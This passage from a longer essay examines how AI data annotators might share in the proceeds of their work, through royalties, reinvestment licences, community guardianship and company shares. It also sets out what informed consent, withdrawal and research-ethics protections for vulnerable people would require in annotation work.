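There is little sign that Karya's royalties amount to much. Karya reports that by July 2026 it had distributed $4.42 million in wages in India and signed up more than 200,000 workers, an average of about $22 each. It publishes no figure for royalties. Policy Circle calls the payments "thin", also without giving an amount. If the wage total includes royalties, workers have averaged less than five hours' pay from the two combined, at the $5 hourly minimum that Karya promised in 2023.

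Earnings vary widely around the average, because some of the people Karya signed up may have done little or no work. Karya profiles four workers who had earned between $535 and $2,762. The highest figure exceeds the limit that TIME described, which was $1,500 a person and was meant to make room for others, so Karya has apparently raised or dropped it.

Small sums can matter a great deal to the people who receive them. Chandrika, a teacher in Karnataka, told TIME that she earned 2,570 rupees ($31.30) for about six hours of reading aloud in Kannada, roughly what she kept from a month's teaching after bus fares. But this was her wage rather than a royalty. Karya also cites a randomised trial with 1,670 households in West Bengal, in which women were three times as likely to take up jobs when the work was flexible and home-based. The trial is good evidence for offering such work, but it doesn't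 show what effect royalties would have.

Karya's aims partly explain why royalties are small. It wants AI to work in neglected languages, so it sometimes releases data for free. Its Vaani project employed 48,000 people to record Indian dialects and then made the recordings public, so no company had a reason to buy them. Buyers' preferences also matter. Chopra said that a company wanting exclusive use of a dataset might pay ten times as much, and that he expected more such demand as projects became specialised. Policy Circle adds that commercial firms would rather buy data outright than keep track of workers' continuing claims.

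Exclusive use is especially likely for alignment training data. Karya's workers judge the quality of Claude's answers in seven Indian languages. A rival might learn something from those judgments, but they concern one company's product, and that company has good reason not to share them. By contrast, a recording of someone reading a story in Kannada is useful to anyone who builds a speech tool, and will still be useful in ten years.

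The promise also doesn't cover the model's earnings, so a developer that buys a dataset once and builds a product worth billions owes the workers nothing further. Chopra describes the workers as owning the data "in principle", which suggests that they depend more on Karya's good faith than on legal title.

The 75 per cent that workers get from the first sale may be worth more to them than the royalty. OpenAI paid Sama $12 an hour, of which a Kenyan annotator got about $2. At Karya's rate she would have got $9. If Sama had kept her wage at $2 but paid her the full $12 each time an hour of her work was resold, 58 per cent of her hours would have had to resell once for her to average $9.

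Commercial vendors might find it hard to match that rate. In 2023 grants paid the salaries of all 24 of Karya's full-time staff. Chopra said in 2025 that each project broke even and that donations funded expansion and work the market would not pay for. But Karya still relied on the Gates Foundation, Google's charitable arm and others to grow.

### Esethu and the 893 hours

Esethu is a licence for African language data that puts the money from sales into more data. The research company Lelapa AI developed it with the transcription firm Way With Words, and *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Researchers can use the data for free. Companies need a separate commercial agreement and must pay a fee, though the licence waives the fee for African companies. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if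 its largest shareholding is African.

The first Esethu dataset contains ten hours of isiXhosa, one of South Africa's official languages, read aloud by eight people. When Rajab and colleagues used it to adapt an existing speech recognition model, the share of words the model got wrong fell from 35.6 to 31 per cent. They tested the model on only 40 minutes of speech from two people, but the improvement suggests a company might find such data worth buying.

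The eight speakers received what the paper calls a fair rate, and they have no claim to the fees. The commercial agreement requires the partners to spend all proceeds on producing more data in isiXhosa or another African language. This benefits whoever gets the next recording job, and isiXhosa speakers in general if speech tools improve. Esethu therefore suits someone who thinks a share is owed to the community rather than to the individual speakers.

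Rajab and colleagues project that reinvestment could expand the dataset from ten hours to 893 in a year, with 700 speakers and perhaps four full-time transcribers. They assume monthly fees that start at 1 per cent of the original creation cost and rise by 20 per cent each quarter. If each new hour costs as much to record as each of the first ten did, the fees would buy the following.

| Quarter | Monthly fees, as a share of the original cost | Hours the fees would buy in the quarter |
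|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.44% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.73% | 0.52 |

After a year the dataset would have grown by about 1.6 hours, to 11.6. Even if the fees rose in proportion to the dataset's size, the total would reach only 11.7. For these fees to bring it to 893 hours, the cost of recording an hour would have to fall to about a 550th of what it was. The paper also calls the growth "approximately 50fold", although 893 hours is about 89 times the original ten. The projection must depend on a mistake or on money the paper does not mention, so it does not show what reinvestment can achieve.

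The dataset does not seem to have grown since. Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025), in *Swivuriso*, list it at nine hours and eight speakers, though they may have copied the original figures. Their own project is a bigger problem for Esethu, because it leaves a foreign company that needs isiXhosa speech with little reason to pay for Esethu's ten hours. The project collected about 504 hours of isiXhosa from 485 paid speakers, as part of 3,000 hours in seven South African languages, and released everything under a licence that lets any company use it for free if it credits the source.

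Three of the people behind Esethu also worked on Swivuriso, so outsiders weren't undercutting them. Marivate and colleagues note that researchers in poorer countries often struggle to access restricted data. An open licence helps those researchers as well as Google, but it brings in no fees. Swivuriso, however, had the money to pay its speakers at the start, and it gave recording work to about 60 times as many isiXhosa speakers as Esethu's first dataset did. If a funder is willing to pay upfront, communities don't have to wait for licence fees.

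### Nwulite Obodo

Esethu was partly inspired by the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, which the legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino designed for African datasets. According to *An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026), anyone in a developing country can use the data on ordinary open terms, but a user in a high-income country must first provide whatever benefit the dataset's provider has asked for. This could be money, computing power, training or a role in building the product.

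Asking for the benefit in advance avoids the tracing problem. A university in Kenya that asked for 10,000 hours of computing time would not need to know whether the user's model made a profit. But the provider has to decide how much to ask for before anyone knows what the data is worth. It also has to negotiate with each user. Tarkowski sees this as partly an advantage, because it makes companies deal with the people whose language they are using.

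The first dataset under the licence was a collection of speech in Dholuo, a language with about five million speakers. CIPIT's *NOODL* places it at Kenya's Maseno University in 2025. People who helped create the dataset chose the licence in workshops. It was still the only dataset under the licence when Tarkowski reviewed the scheme in April 2026. He called the benefit-sharing rules underdeveloped and questioned whether a community could enforce them against a company that ignored them.

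The licence also divides users oddly, because it follows the World Bank's list of high-income countries. When Tarkowski wrote, a large AI company in Beijing owed nothing, while a two-person charity in Lisbon owed whatever the provider asked. A multinational might avoid the obligation by using the data through an office in Nairobi. Lelapa AI wanted to charge everyone outside Africa instead, as Esethu later did for companies. That would cover the Beijing company, but it would also charge a company in Bolivia that is no richer than its African competitors. A threshold based on company revenue would target wealth more accurately than either geographic rule, but the provider would need to see the company's accounts.

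African projects may not be free to choose such licences. In an earlier essay that Tarkowski cites, Okorie says that funders have great power over how researchers share data, and that many require fully open release. A funder that wants communities to share in later gains could start by dropping that requirement. Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* describes the Data Collective, a Mozilla platform that lets communities publish data under their own licence and decide whether to charge for it. The platform makes a scheme cheaper to run, but it doesn't create buyers. Mozilla's older collection, Common Voice, still offers 36,000 hours of speech for free.

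### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media never aimed to sell data, and it has been more successful at keeping control of data than at selling it. It is a charitable broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, and it holds decades of recordings of elders speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language. It wanted software to transcribe them. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days to read phrases aloud, which produced over 300 hours of speech.

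They gave it under Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence. Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) explains that the organisation regards itself as the data's guardian, not its owner. Any benefit must return to the source of the data and support the survival of the language. Te Hiku does not release the data openly, and it decides on requests for access according to Māori custom. Kukutai (2024) adds that the licence for one of its software tools forbids using the tool for surveillance, for tracking, or for building collections of Māori text and speech. Without the last restriction, a company could use the tool's output to train a rival.

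In return, the contributors get tools that they and their children can use, including transcription software, a pronunciation app and a synthetic Māori voice. This fits their reason for taking part. Someone who read phrases aloud to help the language survive might see a $22 royalty as irrelevant or even insulting.

Public money made this possible. According to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), the New Zealand government is funding the main project for seven years from 2020. RNZ, the public broadcaster, also let Te Hiku use archive recordings on condition that nobody made money from the access. Te Hiku's example shows that people will contribute quickly to an organisation they trust, and that a community with its own engineers can produce a useful model without handing over the recordings. Because the project relied on public money, it doesn't show that a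 community can live on income from its data. Few language communities have a radio station, an archive and a government grant to start from.

### Shares in the company

Annotators could also receive a stake in the developer. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion puts 0.1 per cent of its shares, worth $10 million, into a trust for them. If the company grows to $200 billion and issues new shares that reduce the trust's stake to 0.08 per cent, the stake would be worth $160 million, or $16,000 each for 10,000 annotators. Nobody would have to work out which label improved which model or argue about how the company calculates its profit.

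If the company failed, however, the annotators would get nothing. Even if it succeeded, they might wait years, because shares in a private company are hard to sell and young technology companies rarely pay dividends. An annotator who needed the money sooner might sell her interest to a speculator for very little. A trust could forbid such sales, but that would prevent poor people from using their own property in an emergency.

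Companies give employees shares partly to keep them for years, but often need an annotator for only weeks. An annotator who worked for five developers through vendors might hold a tiny stake in each developer, subject to tax and securities rules in both her country and the company's. No large developer appears to offer shares to its outside annotators. If one did, the shares might carry votes, which would raise separate questions about who should govern a model.

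### Cost, tracing and reach

| Scheme | Main cost | What someone has to trace | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty on resales | Keeping accounts for every dataset | Each sale, and each worker's hours | Workers whose data sells again |
| Pool | Finding and checking claimants | Who worked, and for how long | Every eligible annotator |
| Shares | Legal and tax work in many countries | Who was eligible when the company gave the shares | Annotators for companies that succeed |
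| Reinvestment | Running new projects | Licence fees and how the partners spend them | People hired later, and users of the language |

None of the working schemes takes a percentage of what a model earns. Karya's royalty and Esethu's fee depend on the sale of a dataset, which is recorded in a contract and an invoice. Nwulite Obodo requires something from users before they start, and Te Hiku seldom releases the data. All of them charge when data changes hands, because a contribution is very hard to trace once it is part of a model.

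That makes royalties a poor fit for most preference labels, which a developer commissions for its own use and may never sell. A pool divided by hours worked could cover them using only records that vendors already keep, so it is the most practical way to give a share to people on ordinary annotation contracts. The pool would have to be large to make much difference. At 20 million hours of work, an extra dollar an hour costs $20 million, whether the developer pays it through a pool or adds it to the wage. Adding it to the wage gets the money to workers sooner and doesn't require an office to process claims.

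A community can gain from reinvestment even when individual payments would be tiny. A fee of $80,000 divided among South Africa's roughly eight million native isiXhosa speakers would come to one cent each. If the fee were spent on recording instead, it could pay 400 speakers $200 each. The other speakers would get nothing directly, so they would need some assurance that the resulting tools will work in their dialect and be affordable.

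## What informed consent requires in annotation work

Informed consent requires more than agreeing to a job. An annotator can agree to a job by clicking to accept a platform's terms, which usually bind her even if she never read them. Informed consent has four parts. Someone must tell her the facts that bear on her decision (disclosure), and she must understand them (comprehension). She must also be free to refuse (voluntariness) and to change her mind later (withdrawal). She could receive a share of the proceeds and still not know what her labels are for, or be unable to turn down a task that will give her nightmares.

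A signature doesn't prove that someone gave informed consent. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish people who knowingly authorise something from people whose signatures merely satisfy an institution's rules. The annotators' consent form in *LOKI* (2024), a test of whether AI models can detect AI-generated media, has elements of both. Annotators learn that some of the material may come from AI and that researchers may use their labels in papers and talks. But they also declare that they are aware of the "broader implications" of their work, and because the form doesn't list any, agreeing to that clause authorises nothing in particular.

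### Do ordinary jobs need this?

If annotation is ordinary work, a fair contract and a safe workplace might be enough, without a separate consent process. Bricklayers don't sign a consent form before building a wall, and they aren't asked whether they approve of the building's future tenants.

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill give this objection some support in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). They treat consent as a way of waiving a claim that a person would otherwise have. A surgeon needs consent because cutting someone open without permission would be assault. An annotator who ranks travel tips waives no such claim, so she needs to know little beyond the hours and the pay. By the same reasoning, though, a vendor needs proper consent before it shows an annotator child abuse material, scans her face or sells recordings of her voice.

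The comparison also leaves out how much the bricklayer knows. He can see whether he is building a school or a prison, and he probably knows who is paying for it. American employers have had to tell workers about hazardous chemicals since the 1980s. An annotator sees one pair of answers at a time and may know neither the client nor the purpose, so telling her both would only give her the kind of information other workers already get.

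The objection about paperwork is valid, because people who sign a form for every task soon stop reading the forms. One short notice could cover routine tasks, with separate consent for disturbing material, personal data and uses that many people refuse on principle.

### What annotators need to know

The need for disclosure is clearest when the work involves disturbing content. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces the account of Rachael Sawyer, who rated Google's AI products through the vendor GlobalLogic. She received no warning or consent form, and neither her title nor the job description mentioned content moderation. She had ten minutes for each task, and she says the pressure led to anxiety and panic attacks.

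Even the purpose of annotation work can be in dispute. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that Google said raters' feedback helps it measure how well its systems work but does not "directly impact" its models. If so, a rater who believed she was shaping Gemini's answers misunderstood her job, and she could have been told this in one sentence when she started.

Vendors often hide the purpose of the work. Privacy International describes Kenyan annotators who labelled clothing, pedestrians or dialogue under code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst" and did not know what the finished system would do. Vendors have a business reason for secrecy, because a rival could infer a developer's plans from its tasks. But annotators already sign confidentiality clauses, so a vendor could tell them the client's name and require them to keep it secret, as law firms do with their staff. A developer that still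 wanted anonymity could disclose the type of client and the product. That would be enough for most people to give informed consent, though not for someone who refuses to work for a particular company.

Some people would refuse military or surveillance work at any wage. In May 2026 the US Department of War raised the ceiling on its agreement with Scale AI from $100 million to $500 million (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). The agreement doesn't show that any task on Scale AI's Outlier platform served the military, but an annotator who wanted to know would have no easy way to find out.

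A developer can't list every use of a general-purpose model, since it may sell the same model to a bakery this year and an army the next, but it can tell annotators whether it allows military customers and whether it has any now.

Annotators may also want to know whether the model could replace them. Most of the Outlier workers in The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* believed they had been training their own replacements, and an artist said they felt ashamed and guilty about helping to automate the career they had hoped for. Developers know when they are collecting demonstrations to train a model to do a task without a person, and they can tell the annotators who record them, even though they can't predict which jobs will disappear.

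Informed consent also requires telling annotators whether they will share in later earnings from their work. Since 2019, American rules for federally funded research have generally required scientists to tell tissue donors if companies may profit from their samples and whether the donors will share in the profit. An equivalent sentence for annotators would usually be "You will receive no share of later earnings." This would give them no new right to money, but they could take it into account when deciding what pay to accept.

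### Checking that people understand

Vendors already test whether annotators have understood the labelling guidelines. They could add three questions about the client, the content and the right to stop. If reading the consent notice and answering the questions took five minutes, a worker paid $15 an hour should receive $1.25 for that time, which would total $12,500 for 10,000 workers.

Talking to annotators works better, at least in small projects. *Directed Social Regard* (2026) reports on a project that hired four part-time annotators to rate potentially toxic text for eight weeks at $15 an hour. All four signed a consent form first, then worked through difficult examples with the researchers and helped refine the definitions. People who take part in such discussions will almost certainly learn what the labels are for. A platform with hundreds of thousands of workers can't offer these discussions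 to everyone, but it could offer them to workers on its most disturbing projects.

A description can't fully convey what it is like to read about abuse all day. An annotator could give better-informed consent after a short paid trial with typical examples, as long as she could then refuse the rest of the work without penalty.

### Warnings and other safeguards

Most workers want a warning about sensitive content, but they disagree about how detailed it should be. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers and found that 43.4 per cent most preferred a general warning, 30.9 per cent a warning that named the type of content, and 23.7 per cent a list of mental health resources. A fifth admitted answering questions about offensive content untruthfully. Letting unwilling workers leave therefore also benefits buyers, who may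 otherwise pay for false answers.

The timing of a warning matters as much as its wording. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) warned workers, on the screen where they decide whether to take a task, that toxic comments might make them feel targeted or bring back bad experiences. Workers could decline without seeing any comments, and those who accepted then read a longer consent form.

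Annotation platforms provide crude tools for disclosing sensitive content. According to *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), Prolific gives researchers a "sensitive content" switch with optional keywords, and Mechanical Turk lets them restrict adult material to workers over 18. An age limit doesn't tell workers whether they will see nudity or a murder.

Some warnings may increase anxiety beforehand, especially in people who have been through trauma. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Victoria Bridgland and colleagues observed this effect and found that warnings did not make the material less upsetting. So a warning can help someone decide whether to take a job but should not count as protection for those who accept it.

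WellLabeled, a Stanford project run by four graduate students over an academic year, looked for simple protections for people who label toxic material. It was an inquiry rather than an experiment, so it measured no effects. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes the students' meetings with staff at Scale AI and members of Turkopticon, a worker-run group for people on Mechanical Turk. Turkopticon told them about a worker who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide without guidance or informed consent. Zach Robertson, who started the project, also took an annotation job for OpenAI, writing hard reasoning questions for $100 an hour, and concluded that the most graphic work tends to pay least.

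The students recommended telling workers at the start what an assignment involves, letting them move to less toxic projects, and offering help to those who suffer or feel compelled to continue. They also suggested blurring graphic images, which Anubrata Das, Brandon Dang and Matthew Lease had tested in 2020 with Mechanical Turk workers who could selectively unblur the images. Blurring reduced the emotional impact without making the workers' judgments slower or less accurate. It would not help a red-teamer, who has to read and write the harmful text.

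Researchers can also limit how much toxic material raters see. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), the researchers capped the share of comments that scored above a set level on an automated toxicity test at 30 per cent. They also asked the vendor to tell raters that the work was for a study, because raters might otherwise assume it was only for building models.

### When refusal costs too much

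GIZ links the growth of data work in poorer countries to constrained labour markets and high youth unemployment. Need alone doesn't make consent involuntary, since a poor person can validly agree to an operation or a job. Whether a worker's consent is voluntary depends more on how the vendor responds to a refusal.

Suppose an annotator works 30 hours a week ranking recipes for $15 an hour, and her vendor asks her to spend the next two weeks on descriptions of torture. If she can refuse and go back to recipes, she loses nothing by refusing. If the vendor has no other tasks, she loses $900. If the vendor would close her account, she would lose her income indefinitely, so her agreement would be weak evidence that she was willing to do the work.

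Someone who learns about the torture material before joining can refuse and be no worse off than before. If the vendor reveals it only after she has come to rely on the job, the offer becomes closer to a threat, because she could lose that job by refusing. Early disclosure therefore makes her freer to refuse, as well as better informed.

A vendor short of work can't always promise an alternative, but some employers have offered one. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), DeepMind used contractors who were paid by time rather than by task and could divide their time between toxic text and other work. The researchers tracked their wellbeing with a survey. OpenAI described a similar arrangement in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), in which vendors told annotators of the risks before they opted in, counsellors vetted the annotators,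 and annotators could opt out at any point.

These are employers' descriptions of their own arrangements, and some of CWA's respondents feared losing their jobs if they refused. A vendor could test its promise by comparing the hours it gives workers who refused with the hours it gives similar workers who accepted. If those who refused got half as much work the following month, the right to opt out would be largely nominal.

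### Withdrawing from a trained model

When an annotator leaves a project, the labels she has already produced remain, and deleting them would not change a model already trained on them. Scale AI has a comparable rule for personal data. According to a clause quoted by the monitoring service ConductAtlas, contributors may withdraw consent at any time, but this does not affect the lawfulness of earlier processing.

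To remove an annotator's influence completely, a developer would have to refit the scoring model without her labels, then repeat the chatbot training that used the old scores. Any other models trained on data labelled by the old scoring model would need retraining too.

Developers who plan for removal can reduce the retraining it requires. A method that Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021 divides the data into separate parts, trains a small model on each, and combines their answers. With 20 parts of equal size, removing data from one means retraining a twentieth of the system. But an annotator's 500 labels, scattered at random, would almost certainly reach all 20 parts, so the developer would need to keep each annotator's work in one part. The method could suit a scoring model but is a poor fit for a large chatbot, because 20 models that each learned from a twentieth of the data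 would probably be much worse than one that learned from all of it.

Other methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. They are quicker but less reliable. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models from which several such methods had supposedly removed particular texts. Methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities left about 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge in place. That figure rose to 83 per cent after the researchers compressed the models, a routine way to make them cheaper to run.

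Preference labels are even harder to check, because a tester has no passage of text to look for. The surest check would be to compare the adjusted model with one retrained without the annotator's labels, but unlearning is meant to avoid that retraining. Even then, random variation would usually hide one person's effect.

A developer can honestly promise something short of full removal, such as keeping an annotator's labels out of every training run that starts more than 30 days after she withdraws. If 200 people withdrew in a year, the developer would update the dataset 200 times but would not have to retrain a model each time. Annotators should keep their pay for finished work, because losing it would penalize them for withdrawing.

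Such a promise would require the developer to keep a record of who produced each label, which is worse for privacy than deleting names. Withdrawals could also distort the data. If pacifists left after a military contract, later models would learn less from pacifists. That is a reason to recruit replacements with similar views rather than to keep using the labels of people who have left.

### What biobanks do

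Biobanks store blood, tissue and health data for research that nobody has planned yet, so they have long had to ask people to agree to unknown uses. They do this in four main ways.

| Type of consent | What a donor agrees to | A version for annotators | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | A single named study | One project for a named client | Every new use needs a new request |
| Broad | Future research within stated limits | Any training within stated limits | People can't foresee the uses |
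| Tiered | Chosen categories of research | Chatbots but not weapons, for example | Someone must track each choice |
| Renewable, or "dynamic" | Continuing updates and new choices | A message when the purpose changes | People stop replying |

UK Biobank, which holds samples and data from about 500,000 people, uses broad consent. Participants who withdraw can ask it to stop contacting them, to also stop collecting new information from their records, or to stop using their data altogether. It can't recall results that scientists have already produced, and a developer likewise can't easily undo the training of a finished model.

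The usual annotation contract resembles the broad consent used in biobanks because it permits almost any future use. But an annotator who assigns all her rights gets neither the limits on research that come with biobank consent nor the committee that usually reviews new studies.

Tiered consent gives annotators the most direct control over uses they object to, but it works poorly for general-purpose models. If 15 per cent of annotators refused to let their labels be used for weapons, a developer could train a separate military model without them. If it sold a single model to everyone, it would have to exclude those labels entirely or refuse military customers.

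For most labels, broad consent with real limits seems the best compromise. The developer would ask annotators again before using their labels beyond those limits. Many annotators will have moved on by then, so the developer should treat silence as refusal. Otherwise, it could obtain consent by sending requests to email addresses that are no longer in use.

A notice for a red-team task could be short. This one is for text only, with invented terms:

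> You will try to make a chatbot give advice on suicide and violence. You will read and write disturbing text, but see no images. The chatbot belongs to [developer], which will train and test it on your conversations. Its customers include [types of customer, including any military or police]. You will work for up to two hours a day, with paid breaks. We pay $30 an hour whether or not your attacks succeed. You may refuse or stop at any time without giving a reason. We will offer you other work at the same rate for your remaining booked hours, or pay you for them. If you withdraw, we will leave your conversations out of training that starts more than 30 days later. We cannot remove their effect from finished models. You will receive no share of later earnings. Free counselling is available during the project and for six months afterwards. You may discuss this work with a counsellor, doctor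 or union.

Promising other work to people who stop costs the most. If a vendor booked 100 people for 20 hours each at $30 an hour, it would owe them $60,000. If ten of them stopped halfway and the vendor had no other work for them, it would pay $3,000 for unused hours, or 5 per cent of the total, which it could include in its price.

### The complaints against Scale AI

Annotators supply data about themselves as well as labels. On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints about Scale AI's Outlier platform under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts the platform's workforce at more than 900,000. Each complaint concerns one worker. noyb filed two with Austria's regulator and one each with the regulators of France, Italy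 and the Netherlands. Rijo explains that no single regulator has the lead because Scale AI has no main office in the EU.

The noyb complaints about Scale AI's Outlier platform allege that advertising and analytics tools tracked people while they worked. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that a Dutch worker's connection records from May showed trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and others. The French complaint alleges that a tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and typing. The group also alleges that workers had to undergo repeated face and identity checks by a company called Persona, and that Scale AI did not answer workers' requests for their own data.

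Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices, requires consent, and uses the tools to prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people accurately. No regulator had ruled when noyb announced the complaints.

Scale AI appeals to consent, but its *Privacy Policy* (2025) bases identity checks on the company's "legitimate interest" in preventing fraud, a legal ground that doesn't depend on the worker's agreement. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company also relies on legitimate interest for a separate screen-monitoring tool. On some projects, this tool captures the screen about once a minute, including any visible private messages. Workers who refuse it can stay on Outlier but can't do paid sessions on those projects.

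Legitimate interest may be a more honest legal ground than consent for monitoring workers, because European regulators doubt that workers can freely consent to monitoring by a company that controls their pay. A company relying on legitimate interest must show that it needs the monitoring and that workers' rights don't outweigh its reasons. Fraud prevention could plausibly justify recording some work sessions, but it is a poor reason to tell an advertising network about them. Face scans must meet a stricter test. The GDPR generally forbids using biometric data to identify people unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. The regulators will have to decide whether Persona's checks fall under that rule.

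Some personal information comes from the task itself. For *Activating the Annotator* (2026), researchers asked annotators about their own experiences as they labelled offensive posts, and several disclosed discrimination or insecure immigration status. The researchers limited the length of the conversations and did not press people who gave brief answers on sensitive subjects. Consent to label posts does not cover questions about personal experiences, so these need separate consent.

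An annotator cannot consent for other people. According to RTÉ, OpenAI reportedly asked contractors, through a data supplier called Handshake AI, to upload real files from past and current jobs. A contractor may be happy to share a spreadsheet, but the clients and colleagues named in it have not consented.

### Consent by a community

The problem is wider when the data draws on a shared language or culture. In 2022 the Standing Rock Sioux tribal council banished the Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit that had recorded elders and claimed copyright in teaching materials based on their speech. The elders had agreed to be recorded, but many in the tribe did not accept that their agreement gave an outside organisation control over the resulting materials. The Havasupai made a related complaint about research on their blood.

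The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. In a speech project, collective benefit might mean that the community gets a working transcription tool. Authority to control would let the community decide who may use the recordings and for what. Responsibility would require the developer to explain how its work supports the community, for example by training local engineers. Ethics means putting the community's wellbeing first at every stage, including uses that come years later.

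The CARE principles require more than what Dalal and colleagues call one-time consultation, a common arrangement in which a company pays community members once for their expertise. Te Hiku Media comes close to meeting the principles by keeping its Māori recordings and deciding on each request to use them. But the principles are not law, and they don't specify which body holds authority in a particular community.

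An elected tribal council has a good claim to speak for its members, particularly if they can vote it out. But Quechua has millions of speakers in several countries and no body that represents them all, so a developer that got one cultural association to sign could not honestly claim their consent. It could consult several groups, publish their responses and seek consent for smaller projects from the towns that take part.

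A community's approval can't replace a member's own consent. If a council agrees to a project and a woman doesn't want to record her voice, she should be free to refuse without losing access to the school or clinic that the project pays for. She can't stop the model from learning her language from her neighbours, though, so her remaining protection is a fair chance to influence the council's decision.

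Consent is harder to settle when a community's council refuses annotation work that one of its members wants to do. A veto over every label would let leaders control what members earn and which opinions they express, and women or speakers of a minority dialect might have had little influence on the decision. The council has a stronger case if the work involves a sacred song that the member learned on condition of keeping it within the community, because she was never free to sell it alone. A reasonable rule would let the community refuse access to what its members hold jointly, while leaving each person free to sell her own judgment of which chatbot reply sounds polite. A company could still exploit that freedom by hiring 500 individuals to build the language model that the council had turned down. The council could not fairly forbid them to take the work, but it could refuse to endorse the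 model, and the company should not claim the community's consent when advertising it.

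## Research-ethics rules on vulnerable people

It can be wrong to ask a person to do certain work even if she gives informed consent. In the past, people who were poor, ill or in prison often bore most of the risk in medical studies. Research-ethics rules therefore cover how researchers choose participants as well as whether participants agree. Most annotation falls outside these rules, but they can still help people judge whether a vendor has recruited fairly for work that could harm annotators.

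### What the rules require

From 1932 to 1972, American researchers at Tuskegee studied the progress of syphilis in 399 poor Black men and left them untreated even after an effective drug became available. The outcry led Congress to set up a commission, which published its conclusions in 1979. The US health department (HHS) reproduces them in *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission said that, as a matter of justice, review committees should check whether researchers chose a group "simply because of their easy availability, their compromised position, or their manipulability". The Tuskegee study fails this test because syphilis was never confined to poor Black men.

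The commission also said that if a study is risky and offers participants no treatment, researchers should first approach people who already have fewer burdens, unless the study concerns a condition specific to the more burdened group.

American agencies turned these principles into regulations known as the Common Rule. Under the current version, set out in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), an institutional review board (IRB) must find that researchers have minimised the risks and selected subjects equitably. The board must take special care with people who are "vulnerable to coercion or undue influence", such as prisoners and economically disadvantaged people.

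Before 2018, most references to vulnerability in the US Common Rule were not limited to coercion and undue influence, according to PRIM&R, a professional body for research-ethics staff. The narrower wording leaves out people who are free to refuse but would be hurt more than most by disturbing material, although the review board must still keep their risks down.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) developed its *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016) with the World Health Organization. *Revised International Guidelines for Ethical Health-Related Human Research* summarises Guideline 15 as an instruction to researchers and ethics committees to safeguard the rights and welfare of vulnerable people recruited for research. The commentary advises against treating whole classes of people as vulnerable, but it mentions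 refugees, displaced people and the unemployed among those who may need protection.

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) recognizes that vulnerability can depend on a person's situation and change with it. Researchers may include particularly vulnerable people only if the study responds to their health needs and the participants' group stands to benefit from the results. The study must also be one that can't be done with less vulnerable people, unless leaving the group out would worsen its disadvantages.

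The last condition was a response to complaints about earlier practice. Jack Resneck, who chaired the revision, wrote that excluding vulnerable people by default had left "enormous gaps in medical knowledge" about them, according to the AMA's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards*.

The rules are vague about who is vulnerable. Bracken-Roche, Bell and colleagues (2017), in *The concept of 'vulnerability' in research ethics*, compared 11 sets of rules and found that only three defined the term. A very broad definition covers every participant and makes "special protection" meaningless, while a narrow one misses people who need help. The bioethicist Samia Hurst avoids both problems by defining vulnerable people as those who are identifiably more likely than others to suffer a wrong, or to suffer a greater one. Florencia Luna adds that vulnerability has layers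 that depend on how a person's characteristics interact with her surroundings. An annotator might therefore be vulnerable on some projects but not others.

### Why most annotation falls outside them

The Common Rule protects an annotator only if the project is research, the data is about her and the rule binds the organisation running the project.

Under the rule, research means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A developer that buys labels to make its chatbot more polite is improving a product, but collecting the same labels might count as research if it also plans to publish a paper on the method. Even then, the rule applies only to work that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, which leaves out most commercial annotation. American universities generally apply it to all their research on people, whoever funds it, so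 a student who hires ten annotators may need a review board's approval when a company that hires 10,000 does not.

The CIOMS guidelines and the Declaration of Helsinki were written for health research, and neither is law. A developer could adopt their principles, but nobody could force it to.

Even when annotators count as subjects, the research may not get a full review. The rule exempts brief, harmless tasks if the participants agree in advance and the researchers meet conditions on privacy and have no reason to expect that people will find the task offensive or embarrassing. The exemption could cover ranking travel tips but not a week spent persuading a chatbot to encourage suicide.

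Conference rules cover some of the work that regulators miss. In recent years NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has used a checklist to ask authors what instructions they gave crowdworkers, what they paid and whether a review board approved the study. The Association for Computational Linguistics asks similar questions about pay, consent and ethics review. These are mostly disclosure requirements, since authors may answer "no" and explain why, and they do not apply to a developer that publishes nothing.

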